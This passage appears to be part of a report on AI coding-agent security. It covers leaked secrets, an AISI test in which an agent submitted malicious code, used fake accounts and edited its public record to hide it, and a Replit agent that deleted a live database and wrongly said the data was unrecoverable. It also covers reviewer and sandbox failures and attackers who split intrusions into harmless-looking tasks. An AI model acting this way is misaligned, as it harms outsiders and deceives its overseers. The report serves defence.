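*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared GitHub pull requests from five coding agents with human ones between December 2024 and July 2025. The study searched the code added in 8,933 of them for patterns that often indicate a vulnerability, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones, but the differences per line of code were negligible.

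The rate varied more among the agents, at 1.6% for Cursor and 9.5% for Claude Code. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, and a larger change has more places where a suspicious pattern could appear.

Kraishan's findings are compatible with the poor benchmark scores. A pattern search can find a password in the code, but it cannot detect a missing check on who may read a file, the kind of flaw the models handled badly. Developers may also give agents simpler tasks than they keep for themselves. The pull requests came from public projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and from agents that are now well over a year old. Neither study can establish whether today's agents write code that is more secure or less secure than people's on the same work.

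### Secrets in public commits

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. If a commit to a public project includes a credential, anyone can copy it, and deleting it in a later commit does not remove it from the project's history. Security companies call such credentials secrets.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that public GitHub commits in 2025 contained 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

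The doubling had disappeared by the end of 2025. The rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, but fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, effectively the same as for humans.

The annual figure of 3.2% also appears too high. The monthly rate peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, so at most 3.1% of commits contained a secret in any month, and the annual average cannot be higher. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was 13 per 1,000, so by GitGuardian's own totals the annual rate was at most about 2.6%.

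### Whether AI causes the leaks

The higher rate among Claude Code commits does not show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks, because its users may differ from other developers. In announcing the report, GitGuardian (2026) pointed out that AI lets people without formal training build software, and that they may know less about security, ignore the tool's warnings or tell it to include a secret. This is plausible, but GitGuardian does not break down its figures by experience.

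The size of the commits explains much of the difference. From April, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as a human one. Even at the peak, Claude Code commits contained only about 1.2 times as many secrets per line as human ones.

The fall after August has several possible explanations too. GitGuardian links it to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had already started to drop by then. Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most of the people making them in December had not been making them in spring. GitGuardian says commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year, which would also lower the rate, but elsewhere it describes Claude Code commits as still consistently larger.

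The comparison groups are also imprecise. GitGuardian identifies Claude Code commits by a line naming the tool as co-author. If a developer removes that line, or uses an assistant that does not add one, the commit looks human-written.

In Kraishan's data, however, patterns that looked like credentials appeared less often in agents' pull requests (0.9%) than in human ones (2.2%). Claude Code's rate was again higher, at 3.3%, but that is only about eight of its 241 pull requests analysed. If using an agent were enough to cause more leaks, the other agents should also have shown a higher rate than humans.

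The best test would give the same developers similar tasks with and without an agent. The evidence available without such a test suggests that commit size and the mix of users explain a good part of the gap, but it does not rule out some effect from the tool.

AI can still lead to more leaks by increasing the amount of code and the number of credentials that developers handle. Public commits grew by 42.7% in 2025, faster than leaked secrets, so there were about 6% fewer secrets per commit than in 2024. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%, to almost 1.3 million. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, whose documentation often tells users to put credentials there. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that 2,117 of these were valid.

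Leaked secrets often keep working for years. Of those that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% were still valid in January 2026.

### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a platform with an AI agent that writes and runs software. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

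The agent could delete the data because it had permission to change the live database during development work. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the conversation, and the harness did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

*Agent Authenticator* lists four recurring failures in incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. Two of them are that credentials allow far more than a task requires, and that services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for. A database can therefore carry out an agent's valid command to delete everything even when its owner has just told the agent not to delete anything.

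### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

An agent can also harm people who have never used it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most that the models could do.

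In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant instructions for other people's coding agents to follow.

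The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. This only partly explains the behaviour, because the model also acted this way in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

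### Replaying the incident

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this mistake explained the attack. They resumed the task from just before the model submitted the malicious code, using a summary of its earlier work, and simulated everything that followed. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

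Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. But about four additions were enough for it to answer more often than not, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A model's answers to questions about an action are therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a long task.

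Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". The model often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, but the researchers recorded no clearly invalid reasons for the opposite conclusion. For example, it took a CLAUDE.md file in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although any developer who uses Claude Code might have one. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, because it makes the attack look like a legitimate part of the exercise.

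The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

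When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because its reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, though its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning much more often mentioned the possibility that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment (a model reliably acting as its developers and users intend). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested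 explains the change.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's investigation also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

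All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, in which the agent's job was to break into something. It does not show how often an agent would attack other people's systems during ordinary coding work, such as fixing a failing test. The problem has occurred with more than one company's models and in more than one organisation's tests. Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

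## Protecting a developer's machine and build pipeline

Some protections limit what an agent's commands can access, whether a stranger's text misled the agent or the agent made its own mistake. Others check individual actions or inspect the finished work. This section covers the access limits first because they still hold when a check fails.

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent on a laptop that can publish a library to all its users does not meet these conditions. To follow the advice, the date library's maintainer would first have to take away much of the agent's access.

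### Isolating the agent

OWASP recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, a virtual machine or a temporary cloud workspace. Isolation keeps the agent away from private files and other projects, and if the environment is disposable, the developer can delete it along with anything harmful left inside. Isolation does not protect what the developer puts in the sandbox, and code written there can still do harm when someone runs it elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, researchers found ways past the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini's command-line agent and Antigravity. The vendors have patched most of these flaws, though Google downgraded the two reports about its products.

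In the Nx attack, Gemini's folder restriction blocked some of the malware's AI searches but not the malware's ordinary code, which ran outside the agent. A sandbox therefore needs to restrict package installations and tests as well as the agent's own file access.

The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new capability. A sandbox that suits the work can still let most of it proceed without interruption. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises adjusting the sandbox's boundary first if too many routine actions need to leave it.

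### Restricting network destinations

An agent that reads private data does less harm if it cannot send that data anywhere. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). In this setup, Codex's web searches use stored copies of pages. OWASP advises blocking all outbound connections when a task does not need them.

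Attackers can still use an allowed site to get stolen data out if strangers can read what users post there. The Nx malware published credentials on GitHub, which many developers would have to allow. An agent can also leak data this way when no attacker is involved. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it.

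Network limits can interrupt package installations, documentation searches and tests that contact live services. OpenAI's account does not include the number of leaks its limits have prevented.

### Credentials and permissions

OWASP advises blocking the agent from folders that hold keys and cloud logins, and keeping secrets out of the project's files. It warns that listing a file in .gitignore does not stop an agent from reading it. Moving credentials to the operating system's protected storage, as OpenAI does for Codex's own logins, makes them harder to copy but may not prevent misuse, because an agent can run a command-line tool that is already logged in.

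If a task needs a credential, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limiting it to the exact resources and operations required and making it expire when the job ends. Past cases suggest both limits would help. The Amazon Q intruder used a token with excessive permissions, and most of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked in 2026. Neither limit stops an attacker who acts while the job is running and needs only the access the credential gives.

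Narrow permissions take time to set up, and an agent that arranges its own access may choose broader ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control when the request was for read-only access to billing data. The joint guidance says agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

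### Human approval

Requiring a developer's approval before each risky step could catch what the other limits let through, but developers approve nearly every request. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that developers have stopped paying attention.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

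The testers were not protecting their own machines, so developers might do better in practice. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with automated review. Low stakes explain the decline during a session less well, though, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Frequent permission requests weaken the check because almost all of them are safe, so developers come to expect the next one to be safe and approve it without reading. The interruptions also give developers a reason to remove the check. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything.

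Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants were asked to approve or block every action, while others first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower among participants who used them. These participants had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked.

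Developers may review bigger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security. The joint guidance reserves mandatory approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting critical records. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

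### Automated review of actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. It does not receive tool output, which might contain planted text, or the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but misleading. Codex's reviewer evaluates requests to act outside the sandbox.

The vendors' published error rates come from several kinds of test. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

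| Source and test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real actions beyond what users wanted; false alarms from 10,000 real tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic: attacks built by Apollo Research to find failures | 12%, then 7% after fixes | Not reported |
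| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic actions beyond what users wanted; false alarms from real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% in three categories; 9.8% across all categories | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues: operations tasks with unstated limits | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is the most relevant vendor figure for an agent's own mistakes, because the actions came from real sessions. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise overwriting its history. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests the reviewer denied after users had approved them. If some of those approvals were careless,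 some of the denials were correct.

Yang and colleagues obtained much worse results because their tasks deliberately left out important limits. A user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Of 143 actions outside the intended scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool output, so the reviewer had no access to it. When the researchers stated the limits, the three products missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions, and false alarms fell to 2% or 3%. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 full reruns with the limits stated.

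Developers can therefore improve both the agent and its reviewer by saying which files, accounts and systems a task covers. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote the limits from the benchmark's answer key and nobody tried to trick the reviewer.

Automated review can also make prompt injection attacks less likely to succeed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, Codex's reviewer cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Attacks on the latest Claude models almost never succeeded even without a reviewer, so the test could show little about how much protection Claude Code's reviewer adds.

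An automated reviewer uses extra computing power and sometimes blocks useful work. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that repeated false denials may lead users to disable the check or grant broader permissions. Anthropic considers automated review an improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but not a replacement for careful human review of critical systems. Trębacz and colleagues say testers tricked Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees.

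### Fixed and delayed dependencies

A project can specify exact package versions so that a new release does not reach it automatically. OWASP also recommends blocking packages below a minimum age and keeping a list of approved ones, which would stop an agent from installing a package newly registered under an invented name.

Past attacks give a rough idea of how long to wait before installing a new release. The malicious Nx packages stayed up for about four hours and the altered Cline release for about eight, so a three-day delay would have avoided both, but the altered Amazon Q extension went unnoticed for six days. Waiting also postpones security fixes, so maintainers need a way to make exceptions for urgent ones. If everyone waited, fewer early users would notice a bad release, and detection would depend more on scanners and researchers.

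Pinning a version helps only if the installer checks that it received that version, which several agents did not do for plugins before the Plugin4Shell disclosure. Pinning also doesn't protect a project if the pinned version contains malicious code.

### Review before merging

Reviewing a change before merging it mainly protects the project's users. By then, the agent has already run its commands on the developer's machine.

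OWASP warns that reviewers tend to focus on the change they requested and miss edits elsewhere. An agent may also delete a failing test or rewrite it to accept the bug. Reviewers should therefore read every changed file, paying particular attention to tests, dependency lists, instruction files and anything that runs automatically during a build. A project can require named people to approve changes to the most sensitive files.

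This takes time that developers may not have. Daniel Vaughan's *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that lines of code per developer at Meta more than doubled in a year, mostly because of agents, while the share of changes receiving timely review fell. Meta responded by automatically reviewing changes and merging many of them. Those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of human-reviewed code, but their rate should be lower anyway, because the system picks out low-risk changes.

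OpenAI's code review model checks every pull request in the company's internal projects, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that programmers there changed their code after 52.7% of the model's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but it does not measure how many flaws the model misses. OpenAI tuned the model to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some problems.

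### Logs

Logs can reveal a harmful action only after it has happened, but that may be soon enough to prevent more, and they can help investigators work out which credentials to replace. Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed. OpenAI also records users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests, which help to explain why an agent acted.

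The joint guidance says agents should have no write access to logs, and that a person should approve any request to delete them. These limits matter because, in the UK AISI incident, Claude Mythos 5 edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Detailed logs may contain source code and credentials, so they need protection too. A person or a program also has to examine them.

### Instructing the model or removing its authority

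Training and written instructions can make a model less likely to request a harmful action. *SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested security instructions that stay in the model's context for the whole session. An AI model writes them in advance from known attacks, or from cases where an unprotected agent carried out a harmful request. The instructions take up about 2,400 tokens and need no second model while the agent works.

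The researchers used half of the cases in RedCode, a public benchmark, to write the instructions and the other half to test them on six models. Without a defence, 67.4% of harmful execution requests succeeded. A general set of instructions written from known attacks reduced this to 43.6%, about the same as a separate filtering model (42.7%). Instructions written for a single type of attack, known in advance, reduced it to 14.5%. The general instructions also cut the average severity of malware the models wrote from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

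SkillShield caused few refusals of legitimate work, averaging 0.14% across 731 descriptions of ordinary programming tasks. But the researchers left a serious gap by not checking whether agents could still complete those tasks. With one version of the instructions, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of harmful requests but failed to complete 92.5% of them. If the instructions also made it fail at legitimate work, the refusal rate would not show it. The tests also used openly harmful requests, so they do not measure protection against text planted in a project.

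Another design takes permissions away from the agent whenever untrusted text is present. For instance, after the agent reads a stranger's issue, the harness could block it from publishing, accessing credentials or connecting to new sites. CaMeL and the NCSC's rule about matching an agent's privileges to the author of the text, both described earlier, take this general approach.

Such a design gives firmer guarantees because it does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. An attacker may persuade the model to request publication, but the harness will block the request however the attack is worded. Engineers can check the small amount of code that enforces this rule, whereas nobody can test every possible wording of an attack. The guarantee holds only if that code has no flaws and the harness tracks where text came from without relying on the model to identify the source.

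A reviewer that uses judgement may allow actions that a fixed rule would block. Yang and colleagues found that, with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of those anyway, usually because the likely damage seemed small or reversible. A rule that blocked every poorly authorised action would have stopped all 76.

A strict rule would make agents less useful, because almost every coding task involves text from outsiders and the rule would apply most of the time. An agent that had read the date library's issue could edit a copy of the code and run tests in a sandbox, but it could not reply to the issue, install a new package or publish the fix. A person, or a separate agent that had not read the issue, would have to do those things. The rule also doesn't make the agent's code safe, because planted text can still influence a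 patch that someone later runs with more authority. Training and instructions still help reduce how often that happens.

### Protecting the failing-test example

Suppose the date library's maintainer moves the agent, its tools and the tests from the laptop to a disposable virtual machine that holds only a copy of the public project. The machine contains no credentials. A program outside the machine supplies the key for the AI model and retrieves issues through a read-only connection. The network allows access only to the model, approved documentation and approved packages that are at least three days old. The agent cannot edit its instruction file, and it can only propose a patch for the maintainer to review.

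| Input | Worst outcome before | Worst outcome after | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's request | The agent misunderstands it and deletes personal files | The agent ruins a disposable copy of the project | The patch does the wrong thing and passes review |
| The harness's standing instructions | A bad update steers the agent into exposing credentials | A bad update spoils the patch | The same update affects many projects |
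| Tool descriptions from the MCP server | The server's maker steers the agent or steals files | The server misleads the agent about the issue | The maintainer trusts a false summary |
| The project's instruction file | A planted line steers every session on the laptop | A planted line influences the patch | A reviewer accepts an innocent-looking instruction |
| Notes from earlier sessions | One injection affects later sessions | The notes disappear with the machine | The injection works during the current task |
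| The issue and its comments | A stranger obtains private files or publishing credentials | A stranger influences the patch | A subtle vulnerability passes review |
| Source code and tests | A contributor's code takes over the maintainer's account | The code damages the virtual machine | The code escapes through a sandbox flaw or reaches a release |
| Error output | Planted text leads the agent to run harmful code on the laptop | The harmful code runs in the virtual machine | The agent hides the error without fixing it |
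| A package's release notes | The agent recommends a poisoned update and the maintainer approves it | The agent installs an approved package that is secretly malicious | An attack goes unnoticed for more than three days |
| A documentation page | Planted text leads the agent to send out private data | Planted text influences the patch | Someone tampers with an approved site |

Most of the remaining risks concern the patch, so the maintainer's review matters more than before. The virtual machine holds little worth stealing because the project is already public. A company working on confidential code would face a greater remaining risk, since the code could leak through an allowed destination.

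### The same task in a build pipeline

An unattended agent needs stricter limits because nobody is there to approve each action. OWASP recommends giving such agents only the credentials the job needs and no access to production secrets, and requiring a person to approve sensitive actions such as changes to the pipeline.

The maintainers of the date library could divide the work into three separate jobs. The agent would read the pull request and run its tests on a disposable machine, with read-only access to the project and no publishing credential. A second job, with no AI model, would post the proposed patch for review without running it. A third would publish the library only after a maintainer approved the release. Unlike Cline's jobs, these should not share storage that the agent can change.

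These limits reduce the worst outcome from a malicious release sent to every user of the library to a harmful patch that a maintainer fails to catch. An outsider could also run up the AI bill by opening many pull requests. Maintainers can contain this by setting a spending limit and requiring approval for new contributors before the agent runs.

An automated reviewer can add another check, but it needs to fail safely. When Claude Code runs unattended, it stops after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. The maintainers then have to investigate the unfinished job, and legitimate contributors may have to wait.

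## Intrusions in which AI did much of the work

Attackers have much the same reasons as developers to use a coding agent. An agent that can explore an unfamiliar project, run commands and try another when one fails can do the same inside a victim's network. Since 2025, Anthropic, Google and several security companies have described intrusions in which AI did much of the work.

### Four degrees of involvement

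Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that misuse of Claude changed quickly during 2025. In March, he recalls, attackers were copying text from a chatbot to build malware and phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster, and by September one group was using Claude to carry out the attacks.

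The table arranges the main published cases by how much of the work people handed over to AI. GTG-20006 appears twice because it handed over more of the work in some parts of its operation than in others.

| Degree | What the AI does | What people do | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answers questions | Everything else | Everyday research and troubleshooting by attackers |
| Tool builder | Writes malware or exploits | Run the tools | A criminal zero-day exploit (May 2026) |
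| Operator under human direction | Runs commands in victims' systems | Choose targets, approve or redirect the work | Extortion of 17 organisations (August 2025); GTG-1002 (September 2025); the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 |
| Unattended system | Works for hours or days with nobody approving its steps | Build the system, start it and use the results | Parts of GTG-20006, GTG-10007, the ShinyHunters cases and GTG-50029; "exploit_agent" (November 2026) |

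In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers mostly use language models as other people do, to look things up and solve technical problems.

More autonomous attacks do not necessarily do more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic described in September 2026, a person directed every step. An autonomous attack takes less work and is easier to repeat, but the harm also depends on whom the attackers reach and what they take.

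### A zero-day exploit built with AI

In May 2026, Google described the first zero-day it had seen that it believes attackers developed with AI. Prominent criminal groups were planning to use it against many victims at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page. It let an attacker who had a valid username and password skip the second login check. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

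Google does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini. It inferred the role of AI from the exploit's code, which had tutorial-style explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code. Google also has high confidence that a model helped discover the flaw, but the evidence for this is weaker, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

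The type of flaw offers some further support. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the purpose of the login check. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because they look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of input. Frontier models are fairly good at spotting code that conflicts with its evident purpose, although a careful human reviewer could also have found this flaw.

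State-backed groups also use AI to build tools. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

### From extortion to espionage in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude Code in a data theft and extortion campaign against 17 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the intruder started with compromised remote-access accounts, and people remained closely involved in directing the work.

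That later report, published in November, describes an operation in which people did much less of the work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

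The group had built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies, and each task looked harmless on its own. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it found. People decided whether to move from scouting to attack, whether to use the stolen credentials and what data to take.

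Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but does not explain how it turned them into a percentage. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and using a way in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes checking the findings and choosing what to keep. If the shortest times are paired with each other, and the longest with each other, people contributed about 3% to 5% of the total time in these examples. Claude's share of the work therefore depends on whether work is measured by time, decisions or some other kind of effort.

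The estimate also leaves out building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. Klein thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. Skilled operators were still needed, but the AI allowed a small number of them to do more.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Critics first objected that Anthropic had published little evidence. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in. In Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*, analyst Jeremy Kirk said he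 wanted to hear from one of the targeted organisations.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to companies and research laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. So some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account, but the public could not. Anthropic did publish indicators for several later cases in its September 2026 report.

Anthropic was also describing its own product. The news that criminals or spies had misused Claude was embarrassing, but it also advertised the model's abilities, and Anthropic used the report to encourage security teams to try AI for defence. Outside confirmation is therefore desirable, although Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't show that its account is false.

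Some critics doubted that a model could have worked so well. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, a security researcher, who asked why attackers should get what they wanted from a model 90% of the time when everybody else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. But the 80% to 90% estimate measures how much of the work Claude did, not how often it did what the attackers wanted. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

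Ars Technica also questioned the value of automation that succeeded against so few targets. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little of an operator's time, as long as failures do not alert the defenders. Nobody has published a success rate for human teams attacking the same targets, so we cannot tell from this case whether people would have done better.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model when it could have built something in private. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted Anthropic to notice them. Klein's evidence for a Chinese link included overlaps with earlier state-sponsored groups, the choice of targets, activity during office hours and a pause during a Chinese holiday. He said he had other evidence he could not disclose.

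#### What later reports confirm

SC Media listed what the security community would normally want to support such a claim, including technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies. MITRE's entry on the campaign, in its public catalogue of attackers' methods, adds little independent support, because nearly every line cites the same reference and the details closely match Anthropic's account.

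Better support comes from investigators who found other attackers working in similar ways. In June 2026, the security company Hunt.io came across an exposed server with 2,431 files, including victims' source code and the operators' logs. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) describes how Chinese attackers had used the two AI products to automate attacks that breached government systems. So at least some Chinese operators were willing to use an American model, which makes Saade's explanation less necessary.

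Google's investigators described a financially motivated attacker who built a group of agents using a coding chatbot and written instructions. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and handled technical problems without a human operator.

A case from Unit 42 also supports the sceptics. A Chinese-speaking attacker had a DeepSeek model look for targets and vulnerabilities, find exploit tools and start attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed damage came from work the attacker did by hand.

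These findings make it much more plausible that an operation like GTG-1002 took place. They concern other attacks, so they do not confirm the number of victims, the link to the Chinese state or the estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

### Anthropic's cases from September 2026

Anthropic's next set of cases covered December 2025 to August 2026. Attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in all of the cyber operations. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

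#### GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group

Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006 is consistent with public reporting that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make parts for military drones.

The group used AI throughout, from preparing phishing messages to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also tested the group's malware against security products and, if a product detected it, rebuilt it until it went undetected. People chose each target and stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access tokens, ran on a schedule with no human involvement.

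The group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi operators to reach individual travellers. Microsoft separately described that technique in July 2026, which supports this part of Anthropic's account.

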